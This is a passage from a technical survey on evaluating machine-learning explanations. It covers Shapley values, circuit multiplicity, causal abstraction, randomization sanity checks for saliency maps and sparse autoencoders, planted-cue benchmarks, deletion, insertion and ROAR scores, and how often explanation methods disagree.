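One could reply that the sign matters, since feature 1 has a positive score and the output is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that feature 1 has no role in fixing or changing this prediction. They also found that in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

A stronger reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Feature 1 affects the average output even though it isn't needed to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation, but this follows only if an explanation is supposed to identify the features that guarantee a prediction. Their example is still good grounds for not treating the highest-scoring feature as the reason for a decision.

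### Many circuits for one network

More than one explanation can also fit a network's internals. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a set of units and connections that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many different explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

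XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. A network might check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check for the first input without the second and for the second without the first, then combine the results. An explanation of the network should specify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total, to assign each neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect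 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so they don't represent 45,543 different algorithms. But the searches also found different algorithms that passed the same tests. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions.

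These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave a single explanation in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique, since one that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it may be useful even if others would do the same.

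### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The searches in the XOR network matched steps of an algorithm to groups of neurons. In larger networks, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map. They assign some coordinates to a step of the algorithm, swap their values between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This approach is part of a theory called causal abstraction.

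Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the theory doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, and every layer can produce every output. The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

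The proof relies on each input producing distinct activations in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can use these to identify the inputs involved in a swap, then set activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

They showed that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, recording the order of the names. With a non-linear map, this algorithm aligned almost perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. It also aligned, less accurately, with trained models that were too small to do the task. Linear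 maps came close to perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained.

More complex maps did not always succeed. In a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it from limited data.

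### Restrictions that restore meaning

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can't act as a lookup table for every input, so a good alignment provides more evidence about the network. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can store sequences that way.

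Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that allow only rotations are stricter, but they sometimes failed to find meaningful representations at all.

Testing a map on new material is also useful. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear map on names it was not trained on, its accuracy was low because it had learned something specific to the training names. Success on inputs similar to the training data is weaker evidence, because their non-linear maps often achieved it.

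Researchers can also require an explanation to specify where each step takes place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable a separate part of the network. This rules out some explanations, but the XOR results show that several can remain even when each step has its own neurons.

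*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. If the data are not enough to choose between them, researchers should restrict which explanations they allow. If a network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, they should use more varied interventions. The fire alarm has this second problem, and removing both sensors together exposes it.

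The evidence may establish only part of an explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Researchers would need texts in which one changes without the other.

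## Tests with randomized networks and planted answers

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. If the explanation stays the same, it must come from something else, such as the input or the network's architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an edge detector, a simple image filter that outlines objects. Its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, although it doesn't use a network.

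### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained, and computed a new saliency map for the same image at each stage. They also randomized single layers and kept the rest intact. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

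In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the random labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared maps from these networks with maps from properly trained ones. If a map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

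They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
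| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered regions |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs changed | Outline stayed, signs changed |

Gradients and Grad-CAM therefore passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The result in the last row is mixed because of multiplying by the input. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2 in the trained network and 1, 4, −3 and 2 in the random one, gradient × input gives (0, 0, 3, −2) and (0, 0, −3, 2). The absolute values are identical, but both nonzero scores have changed sign. In Inception v3, the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top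 layers were random, but a bird was still recognisable in the maps several stages later. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Integrated Gradients passes if researchers compare signed scores.

A clear failure on a weight-randomization test matters to anyone debugging a model, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't reveal a fault in them. A pass means much less, because although a faithful explanation must respond to the weights, a method that drew a new random pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

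### Noise and untouched layers

Binder and colleagues showed that random patterns don't merely pass but get some of the best scores. For matching patches A and B from two maps, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) ÷ (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean score in a patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. For two patches of unrelated noise, the expected covariance is zero, so the second factor falls to about C₂ ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). If both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.001, that is about 0.01. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may have done well partly for this reason.

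The second objection is that randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give it little relevance before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, LRP maps still showed features such as the outline of a fish. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing one layer may change very little. The class scores of a ResNet-34, for example, remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have remained similar too.

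This objection applies only to partly randomized networks, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. But it does mean the test is a poor way to rank methods by how quickly their maps change. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat gradients on an occlusion-based test.

### Confounding by the task

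Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network will also respond to it. The two networks' saliency maps can then be similar even if the method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

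They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those for random networks. Plain gradients did the same, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

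These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Its earlier failures still matter, because a user who sees a neat outline of a bird can't tell whether the network learned anything about birds. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation method should depend on the model it explains, but they worry that, on carefully chosen tasks, this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the available methods.

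### Revised randomization tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The first averages each method's scores over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise before the maps are compared. Maps from gradient-based methods then looked more alike before and after randomization, while those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so by this measure noise accounts for only a small part of the original differences.

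The second revision randomizes the whole network at once and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates their entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly across the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomization, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 gives 0.25. This avoids rewarding a method just because its two maps are unrelated noise. However, the bins ignore position. A map that moved from a dog to a cat but kept the same mix of scores would have the same entropy.

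Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above gradients, reversing the earlier order, and no method was best on all four. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but still sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP. The output of every real method changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all of them passed a simple yes/no test.

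Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves by measuring whether the results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy test between 0.55 and 0.74. Both revisions usually did better than the original, although some differences weren't statistically significant. They conclude that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation method.

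### The dead salmon

The same control applies to claims about what happens inside a network. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. About one test in 20 gives a positive result on pure noise at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

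*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. In each layer, they looked for correlations between sentiment and the activations' principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some were significant at p < 0.05, but a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests the threshold would be 0.0005.

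The second half of the demonstration used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. The probe predicted sentiment from the random BERT better than chance, and the result still held after correcting for multiple comparisons. Random layers still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible" even though the random BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

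A better comparison is therefore with probes on random networks, rather than with guessing. If B random versions of the network undergo the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + B)

With 100 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 film review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the representations of single words.

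A third experiment did find something the model had learned. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The model's word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than their random counterparts. Both networks used the same trained word representations, so this comparison isolates what the later layers added.

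### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with several random versions. One kept the learned word representations but randomized all other weights, another randomized those representations too, and a third was the model before training. As a negative control, they used a trained model but replaced each word's representation with new noise every time the word appeared.

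A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. To score a description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text matched the feature. In the largest model, scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, features from random versions scored noticeably lower than those from trained versions.

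Random weights can preserve patterns that are already in the text. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz, where z lists the features' activations and D their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. A sparse autoencoder may recover these features, and descriptions of them may be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues illustrated this with small artificial examples but left open whether it fully explains their results.

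The scores did not reflect how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which differed between trained and random models. This spread was measured using entropy, which is 0 for a feature active only on "span" and log 4 for one equally active on four tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens.

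Much of the response to the paper concerned these simple features. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that they inflate the scores because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. Others thought the findings were valid but revealed a problem with the scoring rather than with sparse autoencoders. The researchers largely agree. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones, not that autoencoders learn nothing more. They also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which such scores did distinguish trained models from random ones.

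### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the language model intact and randomize part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using autoencoders with 73,728 features each for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One version had a decoder frozen at random values, so it could learn when to activate each feature but not the feature's direction. Another had an encoder frozen at random values, which largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the "soft-frozen" version, the feature directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

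| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Accuracy of one feature at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

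The first row is for one type of autoencoder and the other three are for another. Guessing would score 0.5 in the second and third rows. The last row combines two results: whether swapping features between prompts changes the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, and whether it leaves other facts unchanged.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained one, and sometimes better. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But the soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, because each feature could still move a long way towards a useful direction. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost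 every useful direction is nearly at right angles to a given random one.

The two fully frozen versions are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstructing activations and editing facts. Detecting a concept with a single feature is the weakest measure for telling trained from random, because some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance.

### Planted cues in images

Randomizing a network can show that an explanation does not depend on the model, but not that an explanation is correct. To test correctness, researchers need to know what the model relies on, which may not be the object being classified.

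Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF in which they control the rule that a network learns. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. The possible combinations of objects give twelve types of image. In the simplest setting, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In a more complex setting, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

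The researchers trained a network for each of seven such rules and tested it on new images of every type. They generated images that differed in only one object to check which objects affected the prediction. They then used IoU to compare maps from ten methods with the objects that mattered, and counted an average above 0.5 as correct.

Most methods did reasonably well on average when the rule involved one object, but all failed badly in some cases. When the rule involved several objects, none of the ten methods scored 0.5 or higher in any setting. The maps also looked much the same for networks with different rules, so a user could not have used them to tell which rule a network followed. Worst-case scores were even lower with more natural backgrounds.

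The threshold of 0.5 is lenient for finding a whole object but can be strict for explaining a network. If a network recognised the large box from its edge alone, a map that highlighted exactly the 36 edge pixels would have an IoU of only 0.36 with the box's 100 pixels. Kim and colleagues knew which object each network relied on, but not which of its pixels. This matters less when a map highlights an irrelevant object, which they found often happened under the complex rules.

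In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted cues in real photographs. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar species. First they kept each label with a probability of 0.5 and switched it otherwise, so that the species no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every photograph with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of it, or changing its brightness or hue.

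If each label is kept with probability r, the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the alteration is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Here that limit is 50%. Seventy of the 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy on new photographs, so they must have relied almost entirely on the alteration. For these networks, a good map should place nearly all of its total absolute score in the altered region.

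None of the five methods tested consistently placed its scores on the altered region, though SHAP came closest. When that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its scores there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. It worked better for some alterations than for others. The methods were also better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction, so Zhou and colleagues counted scores as correct if they fell where the watermark would have been.

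The random labels matter because a network won't necessarily use a strong cue. In 2020, Adebayo and others trained networks to distinguish dogs from birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that a correct explanation would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been faithful.

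Zhou and colleagues also knew where the cue was and only had to add up the scores there. Someone looking for an unknown spurious cue has to notice it in the map first. That is harder when the cue is a change in brightness or hue across a whole photograph, because there is no particular location to highlight. People can also manipulate feature attributions without changing a model's predictions, so they can make the explanations look harmless even when the model discriminates.

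### Planted features in activations

Korznikov and colleagues built a similar test for sparse autoencoders, using artificial activations instead of a language model. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity, and counted how many true features each one recovered.

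When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Unlike features in real networks, those in this test were active independently of one another, so the percentages may not apply to real networks.

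## Scoring explanations by deleting inputs

Tests with planted cues need models built for the purpose, but people mostly want to explain existing models, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. Deletion tests can check explanations of any model. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the input features it ranks highest should change the output more than deleting others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

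In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such scores for saliency maps. For the deletion score, they remove pixels from a photograph, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the probability of the predicted class as they go. The score is the area under the curve, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

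Let s be the model's score for the class it originally predicted, x∖S the input without the features in S, x[S] the input with only those features, and S_t the highest-ranked fraction t of the pixels. Then

deletion = ∫₀¹ s(x∖S_t) dt, insertion = ∫₀¹ s(x[S_t]) dt

Suppose a photograph has four patches and the probability starts at 0.9. If deleting the patches in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is 0.275. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.725.

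A map can score well on these measures by correctly highlighting something outside the object, which it can't do on the test that compares Grad-CAM maps with the object's true location. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road under it.

The two scores often favour different methods. In a comparison on three image datasets, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found that deletion and insertion agreed on the best method for only one dataset. *RISE* is also an explanation method, which averages many random masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 compared with 0.28 for LRP, but LRP had the better deletion score, 0.014 compared with 0.044.

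*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such differences to the starting image. Deletion starts with the original photograph, where a sharp map can quickly remove the decisive pixels. Insertion starts with an image that shows almost nothing, so a map that spreads its scores widely does better because it also restores some of the surroundings.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

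For text, an explanation is often just a set of words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that supported each answer. Agreement with those people measures plausibility, so the researchers added two scores for faithfulness. For a rationale R,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x[R])

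A high comprehensiveness score means that the model becomes much less confident in its prediction when the rationale is removed. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone is enough to keep the model nearly as confident, so lower is better despite the name.

Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "tedious", and a classifier's score for "negative" is 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is.

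| Words in the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "dull" and "tedious" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "film" | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The rationale "dull" has the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness, because the word is enough for the prediction but isn't needed for it. On comprehensiveness alone, it does no better than the irrelevant word "film". DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed both scores, describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

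Infidelity, which Yeh and others proposed in 2019, applies to feature attributions. It measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a random change subtracted from the input, φ·I is the drop in output that the scores predict, and E is the average over many such changes. Lower values are better.

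In the film review, removing one word at a time never lowers the output. If I consists only of such removals, scores of 0 for both words have a perfect infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values of 0.2 each have an infidelity of 0.04. If a third of the changes remove both words at once, the order reverses, even though the model and the explanations are the same. The infidelity is then about 0.053 for the zeros and 0.027 for the Shapley values.

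### Retraining after removal

All these scores come from running the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that if the first pixels restored to a plain background form an oval, a classifier might label the image "balloon". A large change in the output may therefore be caused by the strangeness of the altered image rather than by the loss of important information.

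In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the original network must have failed largely because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

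Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. A saliency method scores better the more its removals lower the new networks' accuracy. They repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

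They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and only the informative ones were left.

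The results on photographs were bad for several popular methods. These are accuracies after retraining with the top 90% of pixels removed, on photographs of food and of birds:

| Ranking of pixels | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
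| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Removing the pixels that gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad did even worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps, both did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects.

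The methods did poorly partly because the researchers ranked pixels by signed score, which put pixels with strongly negative scores last even if they mattered a great deal. Squaring the scores before ranking made gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients slightly better than random. They still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared, so the use of signed scores explains only a little of the difference.

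### What a retrained network can show

ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by training other networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

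The second case is a serious problem for explaining a particular model. The horse classifier, for example, relied on a copyright tag. If someone erased the tag from every photograph and trained a new classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses themselves, and accuracy might hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a saliency map that had correctly found the tag. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in a dataset than about the model being explained.

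According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), retraining can also introduce a new cue, because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels. If the deleted pixels exactly cover a bird, the hole still has the shape of a bird, so accuracy may stay high even though the map correctly marked the bird as important.

The test may also favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, slightly outperformed the paper's own sharper method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network, so a better ROAR result does not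 always mean a more faithful explanation.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets at five levels of removal, and also ran a second version of the test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them. This required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. Researchers can't use ROAR without access to the training data.

### The choice of fill-in

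Without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline input. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for the deletion score, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from what surrounds it. They used a blurred image for the insertion score, because blurring avoids sharp artificial edges.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of fill-in matters by scoring more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the ResNet-50 and the saliency maps the same and changed only the fill-in, using constant colours, several kinds of noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with some of their spatial frequencies removed. The deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially from one fill-in to the next, so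 someone could favour a particular method by choosing a fill-in that suited it.

They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score when deleted features are set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad get it when uniform noise is added to the features instead. For example, in the earlier model 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, setting features to zero makes x₂ look more important because it contributes more to the output, while adding noise makes x₁ look more important because the output is more sensitive to it.

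Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fill-ins, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score comes from images that are far from normal, measured by comparing the network's activations with those for ordinary photographs. They suggest that all insertion tests reward much the same thing, moving the image out of this abnormal range in as few steps as possible. Most of the deletion score comes from photographs that are still fairly intact.

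None of the existing fill-ins tested for deleted parts of an image both removed the information and kept the images close to normal. Filling the gaps with realistic content from another model didn't solve this either. Even when a fill-in covered the whole image, the network usually still predicted some class with confidence. The paper proposes synthesizing an image that leaves the units in the network's second-to-last layer at zero, and using that as the fill-in. This improved the trade-off, but the image has to be made separately for each network.

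### How often methods disagree

Without a trusted score, many people run several methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of the interviewees ignored differences in the size of the scores and looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

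The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If the top three features are income, debt and age in one explanation and income, age and savings in the other, the feature agreement is 2/3 and the rank agreement is 1/3.

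They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Agreement varied widely:

- For a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
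- For an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when scoring pixels.

High agreement can be partly due to chance when there are few features. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

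Some of the disagreement reflects the same difference between sensitivity and contribution. On the defendant data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

People rarely have a good way to resolve such disagreements. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met the problem at work how they handled it. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, and five had no clear answer. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness, and the method this would favour depends on the measure used.

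### Disagreement between the scores

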